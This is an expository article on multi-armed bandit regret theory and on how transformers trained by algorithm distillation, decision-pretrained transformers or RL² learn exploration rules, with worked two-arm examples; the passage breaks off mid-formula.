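# Transformers as bandit learners: learned exploration rules and their regret guarantees

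## Bandit problems, regret and the classical exploration rules

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. William R. Thompson, who wrote the first paper on the subject in 1933, had in mind clinical trials, where a doctor has to choose a treatment for the next patient while there is still little evidence about any of the treatments. Later applications include advertising, web design and packet routing. In all of these problems, the learner has to balance exploitation, which means staying with options that have done well so far, against exploration, which means trying other options in case they do better.

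For most of the history of bandit problems, people designed the rules of play by hand. Since about 2022, researchers have also trained transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, to play. The network takes the record of past choices and payoffs as input and outputs the next choice, and its weights stay fixed during play. To judge how well it explores, we need to know which rules the architecture can express, which of them training produces, how much reward the trained network loses in experiments, and what limit on that loss anyone has proved. Answering these questions requires a measure of lost reward and some hand-designed rules for comparison.

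### The problem and its regret

The $K$-armed stochastic bandit has $K$ options, or arms, and $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the learner picks an arm $a_t$ and receives a reward between 0 and 1, an independent draw from that arm's fixed distribution. Arm $a$ has mean reward $\mu_a$, which the learner does not know. The best mean is $\mu^*$, and the gap $\Delta_a = \mu^* - \mu_a$ is what one pull of arm $a$ costs on average. Regret is the total of these costs:

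$$R_T = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{a_t}\Big] = \sum_{a=1}^{K}\Delta_a\,\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)],$$

where $N_a(T)$ counts the pulls of arm $a$. The right-hand form explains why proofs in this field are mostly about counting: to bound regret, bound how often the learner pulls each inferior arm. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, call this quantity pseudo-regret, because the benchmark is the arm with the best mean and not the arm that happened to pay most in a particular run. Against the luckiest arm, random fluctuation alone would in general add a term of order $\sqrt{T}$ and drown the quantity of interest.

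In a linear bandit, each arm has a known vector $x_a$ of $d$ features, and its mean reward is $\theta^\top x_a$ for an unknown vector $\theta$. Pulling one arm gives information about every arm with overlapping features, so the learner can handle a very large or even infinite set of arms. The ordinary $K$-armed bandit is the special case in which each arm has its own coordinate. Other versions, in which rewards drift over time or an adversary sets them, need other benchmarks, such as dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best arm in each round.

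We can compare the rules on an example with two arms, A and B, where every reward is 0 or 1. After 20 rounds, arm A has 12 successes in 16 pulls, an average of 0.75, and arm B has 2 successes in 4 pulls, an average of 0.50. Which arm should the learner pull next?

### Why pure exploitation fails

The greedy rule always plays the arm with the highest average so far, so it picks A. That may well be the right choice here, but greedy is a bad general policy. Suppose the two arms have means 0.7 and 0.5 and greedy begins with one pull of each. With probability $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$, the better arm fails and the worse one succeeds. Greedy then plays the worse arm forever, because that arm's average stays above 0 while the better arm's average remains at 0. Expected regret is therefore at least $0.15 \times 0.2 = 0.03$ per round, so it grows linearly in $T$.

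Greedy can get stuck on a worse arm in bandit problems generally. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) uses greedy as a baseline known to fail, and notes that with constant probability it never plays the best arm again after its initial samples. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) adds that greedy's regret has a large variance. Most runs have low regret but a few have very high regret, so a handful of short trials can easily miss the problem.

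The $\varepsilon$-greedy rule plays a random arm with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise plays the arm with the highest average reward so far. If $\varepsilon$ stays constant, regret still grows linearly, because the learner keeps playing random arms even after the best arm is clear. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, prove that regret grows only logarithmically if $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, but the schedule requires a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the next best. In their experiments, performance degrades rapidly when the schedule is poorly tuned. For a learner that knows nothing about the gaps and fixes its exploration schedule in advance, Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives a regret bound of order $T^{2/3}$. Exploration that adapts to the observed rewards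 achieves better rates.

### Upper confidence bounds

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins introduced the idea of the upper confidence bound (UCB) in 1985, as *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) recounts. The learner computes, for each arm, the highest mean that is still plausible given the data, and plays the arm for which that ceiling is highest. An arm can have a high ceiling because it has paid well or because it has few pulls, and in both cases it deserves another look. The version that later work uses most is UCB1, from Auer and colleagues. After one pull of each arm, it plays the arm with the largest

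$$\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_a}},$$

where $\hat\mu_a$ is the arm's average reward, $N_a$ its number of pulls and $t$ the number of rounds played so far. For the two-arm history, with $t = 20$:

- A scores $0.75 + \sqrt{2\ln 20/16} \approx 0.75 + 0.61 = 1.36$.
- B scores $0.50 + \sqrt{2\ln 20/4} \approx 0.50 + 1.22 = 1.72$.

UCB1 plays B. Both scores exceed 1, the highest possible mean reward, so they are useless as estimates of the mean and only their order matters. If B kept succeeding about half the time, UCB1 would pull it another five or six times before returning to A.

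The regret proof is short enough to give in outline, and Slivkins sets it out cleanly. Let $r_a = \sqrt{2\ln T/N_a}$ be the bonus. With probability very close to 1, every arm's true mean stays within $r_a$ of its average in every round. Suppose now that the rule plays an inferior arm $a$. Its score must be at least the score of the best arm, and the best arm's score is at least $\mu^*$. The score of $a$ is itself at most $\mu_a + 2r_a$. So $\Delta_a \le 2r_a$, and rearranging gives $N_a \le 8\ln T/\Delta_a^2$. Each of those pulls costs $\Delta_a$, so the arm adds at most about $8\ln T/\Delta_a$ to the regret. The theorem of Auer and colleagues, which holds for any rewards in $[0,1]$ and every horizon, is

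$$R_T \le 8\sum_{a:\,\Delta_a>0}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_a} + \Big(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\Big)\sum_{a}\Delta_a.$$

For means of 0.7 and 0.5 over 100,000 rounds, this bound limits UCB1's regret to about 461. By the calculation above, greedy's expected regret on the same problem is at least 3,000 and grows linearly with the number of rounds.

Lai and Robbins proved that regret on a fixed problem must grow at least logarithmically for any rule that pulls inferior arms rarely on every problem (more rarely than any power of $T$). Such a rule must still pull each inferior arm at least about $\ln T/\mathrm{kl}(\mu_a,\mu^*)$ times as $T$ grows, where $\mathrm{kl}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how hard it is to tell two reward distributions apart. The condition on the rule is needed because a policy that always plays arm A has zero regret when A is best, though it pulls an inferior arm every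 round when A is not. With means of 0.7 and 0.5 the divergence is about 0.087, so regret must eventually grow at least like $2.3\ln T$. The corresponding constant in UCB1's guarantee is 40. Most of that difference comes from looseness in the rule and its analysis, and according to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi a refined version with a smaller bonus brings the constant close to $1/(2\Delta)$, which is 2.5 here.

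The logarithmic bound grows without limit as the gap shrinks, even though playing an arm that is nearly as good as the best adds almost no regret per round. Treating small gaps separately fixes this. Arms with gaps below a threshold $\epsilon$ add at most $\epsilon T$ regret in total, and the other arms add at most order $(K/\epsilon)\ln T$. Choosing $\epsilon = \sqrt{K\ln T/T}$ balances the two terms and gives regret of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ whatever the gaps are. This bounds the worst-case regret, the largest regret over a class of problems. Every algorithm has worst-case regret of at least order $\sqrt{KT}$, and MOSS, a modified UCB rule, matches this lower bound by removing the logarithmic factor.

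UCB1 therefore has both a $\log T$ rate and a $\sqrt{T}$ rate. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) proves that the change between them occurs at the same threshold, $\sqrt{K\ln T/T}$, with gaps measured in units of the reward noise. When every gap is well above this threshold, the Lai–Robbins formula describes UCB1's regret accurately; when the smallest gap is at or below it, the formula can be arbitrarily loose. For two arms and 10,000 rounds the threshold is about 0.04, so an experiment at that horizon on arms that differ by 0.02 gives little evidence for or against logarithmic regret.

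For linear bandits the corresponding rule is LinUCB. It fits $\theta$ by regularised least squares and adds a bonus for directions in feature space that the data have covered poorly:

$$V = \lambda I + \sum_s x_{a_s}x_{a_s}^\top,\qquad \hat\theta = V^{-1}\sum_s r_s x_{a_s},\qquad \text{play } \arg\max_a\; x_a^\top\hat\theta + \beta\sqrt{x_a^\top V^{-1}x_a}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a small positive constant, $\beta$ sets the amount of optimism, and the sums run over past rounds. If every arm has its own coordinate, the bonus becomes $\beta/\sqrt{\lambda + N_a}$, which, like the UCB bonus, shrinks as the arm is pulled more. *Using Confidence Bounds for Exploitation-Exploration Trade-Offs* (Auer, 2002) was an early application of confidence bounds to linear rewards and reduced the best known regret in that setting from order $T^{3/4}$ to order $T^{1/2}$. The benchmark is now order $d\sqrt{T}$ up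 to logarithms, which does not depend on the number of arms $K$. With 1,000 arms and five features, the factor multiplying $\sqrt{T}$ is $d = 5$, compared with $\sqrt{K} \approx 32$ when the features are ignored.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson's rule is older and randomized. The learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses belief about the arms before any data, and updates it after each reward to get the posterior. It then plays each arm with the posterior probability that the arm is the best one. It can do this without computing that probability, by drawing one mean for each arm from the posterior and playing the arm with the highest draw.

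With 0/1 rewards and a uniform prior on each arm's success rate, the posterior after $s$ successes and $f$ failures is a Beta$(s+1, f+1)$ distribution. That gives Beta(13, 5) for A and Beta(3, 3) for B. The probability that B is the better arm is about 16%, so Thompson sampling plays B with that probability and A otherwise.

Thompson (1935), in *On the Theory of Apportionment*, found a way to get this probability without calculus, which makes a good check. He bent the lid of a cardboard box into a triangle, put in ball bearings of two colours, shook it, and read off the order in which they lined up. Each arm gets one more ball than its number of pulls, so B gets 5 white balls and A gets 17 black ones. B has 2 failures and A has 4, so the rule is to play B if the third white ball comes before the fifth black one. The first seven balls always decide this, and B is played if at least three of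 them are white. That happens in 27,336 of the 170,544 possible sets of seven, or 16.0%.

Thompson matched probabilities to equalize the risks of the two possible errors. If $P$ is the probability that a treatment is better than its rival, assigning patients to it with probability $P$ makes the risk of wrongly using either treatment $P(1-P)$. In one of his trials of the box, one treatment always failed and the other failed half the time. In four runs of 40 patients each, 5, 9, 7 and 5 patients received the treatment that always failed. The first logarithmic regret bound for Thompson sampling came much later, in 2012, according to Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, who report that its regret is essentially that of UCB.

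### Regret averaged over a prior

Thompson sampling needs a prior to run, and a prior also offers another way of keeping score. Let the unknown parameters $\theta$ of the problem be random, with a known prior distribution, and write $R_T(\theta)$ for the regret on the problem that $\theta$ describes. Bayesian regret and worst-case regret are then

$$\mathrm{BR}_T = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\text{prior}}\big[R_T(\theta)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sup_{\theta} R_T(\theta).$$

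A worst-case regret bound is also a Bayesian regret bound for any prior on the same class of problems, because an average never exceeds a maximum. The converse is false, and the gap can be large. Suppose there are two arms and 500 rounds. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 0.5, while arm 2 has a mean reward of 0.1 in 999 problems out of 1,000 and 0.9 in the remaining one. A policy that never pulls arm 2 has no regret in the common problems and a regret of $0.4 \times 500 = 200$ in the rare one, so its Bayesian regret is 0.2. No policy does better on average, because even a single pull of arm 2 adds 0.4 to the regret in almost every problem. Yet in the rare problem, this policy misses 200 of a possible 450 in expected reward and never learns that arm 2 is better.

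That example matters for trained networks because the mix of problems in the training data works much like a prior. A network can have low average regret on bandits drawn from that mix but linear regret on a bandit that is rare in it.

The greedy rule is a more natural example of the same split. It has linear regret on a fixed two-armed problem, yet *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (2020) proves that, in the most favourable setting it considers, a sequential greedy rule has Bayesian regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms once there are more than about $\sqrt{T}$ arms. When that many arms are drawn from the prior, very probably at least one is both close to the best and lucky enough never to have a poor running average. The rule can stick with that arm and incur little regret without deliberate exploration.

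The two measures agree in a linear example from Russo and Van Roy (2013), *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, where $\theta$ is uniform on a sphere and the arms fill a ball. By symmetry, every problem is equally hard for posterior sampling (another name for Thompson sampling), so its average regret equals its worst-case regret. The paper also shows that if the true prior never gives any region more than $c$ times the weight that the assumed prior gives it, Bayesian regret is at most $c$ times what it would be if the assumed prior were right. This bound would not help a learner who gave the rare problem in the arm 2 example no weight, because $c$ would be infinite.

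Their main results are Bayesian regret bounds for Thompson sampling, of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ for $K$ arms and $d\sqrt{T}\ln T$ for linear bandits, the latter optimal up to the factor $\ln T$. The argument borrows UCB's machinery although Thompson sampling computes no confidence bounds. Given the history, the arm that Thompson sampling plays, $A_t$, and the truly best arm, $A^*$, have the same probability distribution; that is just what the rule says. So for any upper bounds $U_t$ that depend only on the history, $U_t(A_t)$ and $U_t(A^*)$ have the same expected value, and

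$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_{A^*}-\mu_{A_t}] = \mathbb{E}[\mu_{A^*}-U_t(A^*)] + \mathbb{E}[U_t(A_t)-\mu_{A_t}].$$

The term with $A^*$ is at most very small when the bounds are valid, and the term with $A_t$ is about the width of a confidence interval, which shrinks with every pull of that arm. Any UCB analysis that works this way therefore carries over. The step requires the true prior, which is why the result concerns Bayesian regret.

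### The Bayes-optimal policy

Thompson sampling uses the posterior but does not plan. Given a prior and a horizon, there is a policy with the highest expected total reward, the Bayes-optimal policy. It also has the lowest Bayesian regret, because the benchmark $T\,\mathbb{E}[\mu^*]$ is the same for every policy. Working backwards from the last round defines it. Let $V_m(h)$ be the best expected reward from $m$ remaining rounds after history $h$, with $V_0 = 0$. Then

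$$V_m(h) = \max_a \Big\{\mathbb{E}[\mu_a \mid h] + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{m-1}(h')\mid h, a\big]\Big\},$$

where $h'$ is the history after one more pull of $a$. The first term in the braces is the immediate payoff, and the second includes whatever the new observation is worth later on.

In the two-arm example, the best choice depends on how many rounds remain. The posterior means are $13/18 \approx 0.72$ for A and $1/2$ for B. Lifting B above A would take at least five further results, such as five straight successes on B, which would raise its mean to $8/11 \approx 0.73$. With five or fewer rounds left, the Bayes-optimal policy therefore plays A every time, because no rounds would remain in which to use what it learned about B. With many thousands of rounds left, it will test B again at some point, because a 16% chance that B is better justifies a few pulls with a small expected loss. UCB1 ignores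 the horizon. It would play B even on the last round and give up about 0.22 in expected reward, whereas Thompson sampling would give up 0.036, since it plays B only about one time in six.

The optimal policy is hard to compute. For independent 0/1 rewards, the recursion only needs to track each arm's success and failure counts, which are a sufficient statistic, meaning that they contain all the information the history gives about the unknown means. Even so, five arms and 500 rounds allow about $6\times10^{18}$ different sets of counts. In 1979, John Gittins found a shortcut for independent arms, an unlimited horizon and rewards discounted at a constant rate. In this setting, the optimal policy calculates a number for each arm from that arm's data alone, now called the Gittins index, and plays the arm with the highest index. An arm's index is the guaranteed payment per round at which the learner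 would be indifferent between taking the payment forever and playing the arm with the option of switching to the payment later. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi place this work in a separate branch of the field, where the statistical model is known and the problem is "essentially of computational nature". Gittins's theorem does not extend to a fixed number of undiscounted rounds, which is the setting of most transformer experiments.

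### A transformer as a bandit policy

Each of these rules takes a history of arms and rewards and returns a distribution over the next arm, even if UCB1 puts all its probability on one. A transformer can do the same. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses a design that *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail for bandits. Each past round becomes one token, the unit of input that a transformer processes. The token is a short vector containing a code for the arm, followed by the reward. With two arms, a success on A could be $(1,0,1)$ and a failure on B $(0,1,0)$. A fixed start token comes first, so the 20-round history makes 21 tokens.

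The network maps each token to a longer vector and adds a vector that marks its position in the sequence. Then come several layers, each with two steps. Causal self-attention lets every position gather information from itself and the positions before it, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. A last linear map turns the vector at the final position into one score per arm, and the softmax function turns the scores $z_a$ into probabilities:

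$$\pi(a \mid D_t) = \frac{e^{z_a(D_t)}}{\sum_{b} e^{z_b(D_t)}},$$

where $D_t$ is the history of the first $t$ rounds. To play a new bandit, the network begins with the start token alone, and its output at that point acts as its prior over which arm is best. The program samples an arm from the output, observes the reward, appends the new pair as a token and runs the network again. No weight changes at any stage. Whatever learning happens within the game happens because the input gets longer. Training, which sets the weights beforehand, can use several different objectives.

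For the running example, the distributions that would reproduce each rule are these.

| Rule | Quantity compared (A, B) | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | averages 0.75, 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| UCB1 | scores 1.36, 1.72 | 0 | 1 |
| Thompson sampling, uniform priors | chance of being best 84%, 16% | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Bayes-optimal, uniform priors, five or fewer rounds left | posterior means 0.72, 0.50 | 1 | 0 |

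The classical rules in the table need only four numbers, the pulls and successes of each arm. The transformer receives the ordered list of rounds and must compute these counts from it. There are 52,907,400 different 20-round sequences that end in 12 successes from 16 pulls of arm A and 2 from 4 pulls of arm B, and each classical rule treats them all the same way. Chen and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about the rewards, any network that behaves as a posterior sampler must do so too. The architecture does not guarantee this, because the position vectors encode the order of the rounds.

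Softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, so a network that samples from its output always has some chance of playing an inferior arm, even when the evidence against it is strong. If that chance settles at 1% and the gap is 0.2, the network loses an average of 0.002 per round indefinitely, so its regret grows linearly, as it does for $\varepsilon$-greedy with a constant $\varepsilon$. Logarithmic regret requires the chance to fall roughly as $1/t$, so the difference between the scores has to keep growing like $\ln t$, even though the network uses the same weights at round 20 and at round 20,000. Playing the highest-scoring arm instead of sampling removes the leftover randomness, but also the randomness that Thompson sampling relies on to explore.

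## What each training objective teaches the network to do

Researchers have trained networks to play bandits in three main ways. Algorithm distillation trains the network to copy the recorded choices of an existing bandit algorithm. The decision-pretrained transformer, or DPT, learns to predict which arm is best. RL² uses one reinforcement learning algorithm to train another, rewarding the network for the payoffs it collects. All three start by drawing many bandit problems from a fixed distribution called the training prior.

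To see what each objective teaches, suppose the network can represent any policy and training reaches the exact optimum on unlimited data. After the 20-round history in which arm A had 12 successes in 16 pulls and arm B had 2 in 4, this network may always play B, play B 16% of the time, or never play B, depending on the objective.

### Copying a recorded algorithm

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran a learning algorithm from scratch on many problems and saved each run from its first choice to its last. A run starts with clumsy exploration and ends with good play, so it records the process of learning as well as its result. They then trained a transformer to predict every recorded action from the part of the run that came before it, with the loss

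$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\ln \pi\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid D_{t-1}^{(n)}\big),$$

where $a_t^{(n)}$ is the arm that the source algorithm played in round $t$ of run $n$, and $D_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is the history up to that point. The network receives the rewards as input, but nothing in the loss favours high reward.

A short calculation shows where the minimum lies. Collect all training examples that share one particular history $D$, and let $q(a \mid D)$ be the fraction of them whose label is arm $a$. The average loss on these examples is

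$$-\sum_a q(a\mid D)\ln\pi(a\mid D) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi).$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures how random the labels are, and the network cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $q$, so a perfect learner outputs the label frequencies for each history.

In algorithm distillation, those frequencies are the source algorithm's choice probabilities. If UCB1 produced the runs, the label after the 20-round history is always B, so the network always plays B. If Thompson sampling produced them, the network plays B 16% of the time after that history. If the source picks arms at random, the network learns to do the same, and its regret grows linearly. Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, point out that no number of recorded runs can make up for a source that performs badly.

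Laskin and colleagues tested the method on bandits with 10 arms and 100 rounds, using a UCB algorithm as the source. The distilled network learned new problems in context and did nearly as well as UCB, even on problems that differed systematically from the training set. The same network trained only on expert runs could not learn reliably, although it beat random play on problems like those in training. The calculation above suggests that this is because an expert that already knows the best arm plays it in every round, so the best prediction is always the arm already in the history. A network that has learned this guesses an arm in round 1 and then repeats it regardless of the reward.

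A network trained to copy a learning algorithm can learn faster than its source if the training data skip steps. In navigation tasks, Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of each run. The network then had to predict actions from a policy with about ten times as much practice as the visible history showed, and it learned to improve faster than the source had. In a bandit, the same method would train the network to act after 20 rounds roughly as the source acts after 200. It would commit to an arm sooner, but with only 20 rounds of evidence about which arm is best.

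The network also needs enough of the history in its input. In the navigation tasks, Laskin and colleagues needed contexts of two to four episodes to get a near-optimal learner. UCB1 depends on pull counts since the first round, so a network whose input covers only the latest part of a long game cannot reproduce it exactly.

### Predicting the best arm

Lee and colleagues kept the histories and changed the labels. For each training problem they generate a history by some means and label every point in it with the problem's best arm, which they know because they created the problem. The loss for one history is

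$$-\sum_{t}\ln\pi(a^*\mid D_t).$$

In the basic bandit experiment, with five arms and up to 500 rounds, the histories came from random pulls rather than a sensible strategy. Each problem had its own random set of pull frequencies, with extra weight on one random arm, and the pulls were sampled from those frequencies.

By the same calculation as before, a perfect learner outputs the frequencies of the labels given the history, which are now $P(a^* = a \mid D)$. Suppose success rates in the training prior are uniform between 0 and 1, and a million training problems produce the 20-round history. B is the better arm in about 160,000 of them. A network that gives B a probability of 0.16 has an average loss of 0.44 on these examples. One that gives B 0.01 has a loss of 0.75, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each arm 0.5. The loss cannot reach zero because the history does not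 determine which arm is better.

It remains to show that these frequencies are the probabilities that Thompson sampling uses. Let $\theta$ stand for the unknown parameters of the problem and let $f(a_t \mid D_{t-1})$ be the probability that the logging algorithm, the one that chose the actions in the history, plays $a_t$. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\prod_t f(a_t\mid D_{t-1})\,p(r_t\mid\theta,a_t)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\prod_t p(r_t\mid\theta,a_t).$$

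The factors $f$ do not contain $\theta$, so they cancel when we normalise. This leaves the ordinary posterior, which depends only on the prior and the rewards. Summing it over the problems in which arm $a$ is best gives $P(a^*=a\mid D)$, and Thompson sampling plays arm $a$ with this probability. Drawing the next arm from the network's output is therefore Thompson sampling with the training prior.

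Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) had worked out the core of this argument for sequence prediction in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. They showed that a predictor trained on cross-entropy converges to the Bayesian mixture of the sources in its training data, and they gave training templates for Thompson sampling and Bayes-optimal agents.

Theorem 1 of Lee and colleagues extends the result from a single choice to a whole run. For any problem and any starting history, a run of the network has the same probability distribution as a run of Thompson sampling with the training prior. For bandits the proof is a simple induction. If the two have the same distribution over histories up to some round, they choose the next arm with the same probabilities and receive rewards from the same bandit, so their histories one round later also have the same distribution.

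Lee and colleagues' theorem also covers problems in which actions change the state of the environment. There, posterior sampling draws one possible problem and follows its best policy for a whole episode. To match this, Lee and colleagues add the choices already made in the episode to the network's input. The addition makes no difference in bandit problems, where an episode lasts one round.

The theorem assumes that the network's output equals $P(a^*\mid D)$ for every history $D$. Lee and colleagues support this assumption with a standard bound for maximum-likelihood training. If the network has $|\mathcal F|$ possible settings and one of them is exactly right, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the $N$ training examples, the average squared error is at most $8\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)/N$. The error is the sum over arms of the absolute differences between the network's probabilities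 and the correct ones, so its square is at most 4.

This bound is uninformative at the scale of their experiment. They trained a four-layer bandit transformer with about 50,000 weights on 100,000 examples. If we count every 32-bit setting of the weights as a separate candidate, the bound comes to about 89. The bound also averages over the training histories, whereas a deployed network's histories depend on its own choices. An exact fit therefore has to be assumed, and Chen and colleagues found that trained DPT models violate conditions that any exact posterior sampler must meet.

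### Histories that leak the answer

The factors $f(a_t\mid D_{t-1})$ cancelled in the proof because the logging algorithm chose its arms from the history alone. Lee and colleagues call such data compliant. Given the history, the next logged action must be independent of which problem generated the data. Random play, UCB and Thompson sampling all produce compliant data.

Their Proposition 6.4 states that two sets of training data lead to the same target if they differ only in the logging algorithm, and both are compliant and contain the same possible histories. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, prove a similar result for any loss function. This is the main difference from algorithm distillation, which trains the network to copy the player that produced the histories, so a poor player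 teaches it to play poorly. When the label is the best arm, histories from a poor player do not harm the target. For example, Lee and colleagues trained a DPT on linear bandits with histories from a Thompson sampler that ignored the arms' features, and the target is still posterior sampling for linear bandits.

The condition that the data contain the same histories matters in practice. Suppose UCB1 is the logging algorithm and always starts by pulling A and then B. The training data then include no game that opens with B or with two pulls of A. Thompson sampling with uniform priors departs from the opening A, B in three games out of four, and after such an opening the training loss does not constrain the network's output.

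A more serious failure occurs when the logged actions carry information about the answer. Suppose the logger knows the better arm and plays it with probability 0.8 in every round, regardless of past rewards. Now $f$ does depend on the problem. In the 20-round history, the pull counts alone multiply the odds that A is better by $4^{16}/4^{4} = 4^{12}$, or about 17 million. The posterior probability that B is better drops from 16% to about one in 88 million, and a perfect learner trained on this data outputs the smaller number. That probability is correct for the training data but badly wrong in play, when the network has made the pulls itself without knowing which arm is better.

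The error appears after one round. If the network first pulls A and the pull fails, then based on the reward alone, the probability that A is the better arm is 1/3. In the training data, however, a pull of A is four times as likely when A is better, so the target is 2/3. The network therefore becomes more inclined to play A after a failure on A than it was before it had any data. The error is most extreme when the training data come from an expert that always plays the best arm. It is milder in algorithm distillation with skipped steps, where rewards that the network never sees influenced the recorded actions.

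Lee and colleagues trained a second model on histories they had biased towards the best arm. When tested on fixed histories it hadn't collected, the model behaved like the lower confidence bound rule, which subtracts the uncertainty bonus from each arm's average instead of adding it and so avoids arms with few pulls. This helps when the histories come mostly from expert play, where an arm often has few pulls because it is bad, and the second model did better than the first on such histories. Avoiding arms with few pulls hurts a learner that has to explore by itself.

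### Why the network has to sample

Lee and colleagues choose the arm to which DPT assigns the highest probability when the history is fixed, but sample an arm from DPT's output probabilities when learning online. The sampling is essential because DPT has no other way to explore.

In the two-arm example, A has an 84% probability of being the best arm, so a network that always takes the most probable choice plays A and gets no new information about B. Suppose A's true mean is 0.75 and its observed average stays close to that. B's posterior stays at Beta(3, 3), which leaves about a 10% chance that B is better, and the network never tests this, however long the game lasts. Averaged over B's posterior, the regret is about 0.007 per round, or roughly 700 over 100,000 rounds. A network that samples would keep pulling B about once in ten rounds until the evidence showed which arm was better.

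The choice of loss function can remove exploration in the same way. Squared error is a natural loss for continuous actions such as prices, but Wang, Pan and colleagues show that a network that minimizes this loss perfectly plays the posterior mean of the best action. They prove that in some linear bandit and pricing problems, this policy has linear regret for every possible value of the unknown parameters.

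For example, average sales at price $p$ might be either $20-p$ or $8-0.2p$, with equal prior probability. The best price is 10 in the first case and 20 in the second, so the posterior mean of the best price starts at 15. At that price, average sales are 5 in both cases. If the noise is also the same, sales data at that price can't distinguish the two cases, and the network charges 15 forever. It loses 25 in expected revenue per round in the first case and 5 in the second.

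Wang, Pan and colleagues did not see their trained networks get stuck like this. They attribute this to small errors in a real network adding enough randomness to generate information. Cross-entropy over a finite set of arms avoids the problem by design, because its minimiser is a distribution from which the program can sample.

### Maximising reward

Under the oldest of the three objectives, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward, without labels or recorded histories. In *RL²* (Duan et al., 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang et al., 2016), the network plays a bandit drawn from the training prior for a fixed number of rounds, clears its memory, and moves on to another bandit. Both papers used recurrent networks, which carry a memory state from round to round, but a transformer can take their place.

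The algorithms they used are refinements of the policy gradient,

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla\ln\pi(a_t\mid D_{t-1})\sum_{s\ge t} r_s\Big].$$

Each choice gets credit for all the reward that follows it. Training can therefore make the network more likely to pull a doubtful arm early, if the network uses the information to earn more reward many rounds later. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, observes that the objective implicitly requires exploration, because exploring early raises the rewards of later episodes.

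Duan and colleagues note that maximising total reward amounts to minimising regret. The equivalence is exact without discounting, so the perfect learner is the Bayes-optimal policy for the training prior and horizon. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on prediction and bandit tasks. They found that trained agents behave like Bayes-optimal ones, that the two kinds of agent have similar enough internal computations for one to approximately simulate the other, and that Bayes-optimal agents are fixed points of the training process.

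In the last round of the two-arm example, a perfect reward maximiser therefore plays A, while a perfect DPT still plays B 16% of the time because its target depends on the history and the prior but not on the number of rounds left. A network that maximises reward has to account for the horizon, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues gave theirs the current round number as an input.

Thompson sampling falls well short of the Bayes-optimal policy in very short games. With two arms, uniform priors and two rounds, random play earns 1 on average. The Bayes-optimal policy stays with its first arm after a success and switches after a failure, which earns $13/12$. Thompson sampling earns $37/36$, only a third of the possible gain over random play. A DPT that always takes its most probable arm would match the Bayes-optimal policy here, although the same practice performs very badly in long games. Duan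 and colleagues ran experiments with 5 arms and 10 rounds, in which Thompson sampling earned 5.7 on average and RL² earned 6.7.

The same dependence on horizon explains how a trained network can beat the Gittins index, which is optimal for endless games with discounted rewards. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017), which applied this kind of training to a network with attention, notes that the network can beat the index in short games by exploiting sooner.

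The Bayes-optimal policy also depends on the prior, so it can do worse when the test problems differ from the training problems. In the 10-arm experiment of Laskin and colleagues, reward was more likely under the odd-numbered arms in 95% of the training problems, and under the even-numbered arms in 95% of the test problems. The network trained to copy UCB handled the reversal, because UCB ignores arm numbers, but the RL² network did not. The Bayes-optimal policy for the training problems would also start with the odd arms, but it would switch after enough failures, because reward was more likely under the even arms in 5% of those problems.

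Training to maximise reward can fall short of the best policy the network can represent. In experiments by Duan and colleagues with 50 arms and 500 rounds, RL² earned 438.9, against 463.7 for an approximation of the Gittins index. They then trained the same architecture to imitate recorded Gittins runs, which is essentially algorithm distillation, and it matched the Gittins result. The shortfall therefore came from the training, not from the network's capacity. Imitation gives the network a separate target at every round, while under reward maximisation it has to infer from the total reward which of its 500 choices were good.

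### Imitating an expert in general

Lin and colleagues put the supervised methods into one framework. A logging algorithm produces a full history $D_T$, and an expert supplies the action labels. The expert may see more than the network does. It may know the whole record $D_T$, including the rounds still to come, or the problem $M$ itself. A perfect learner then imitates

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{expert's choice probabilities given } D_T \text{ and } M \;\big|\; D_{t-1}\big],$$

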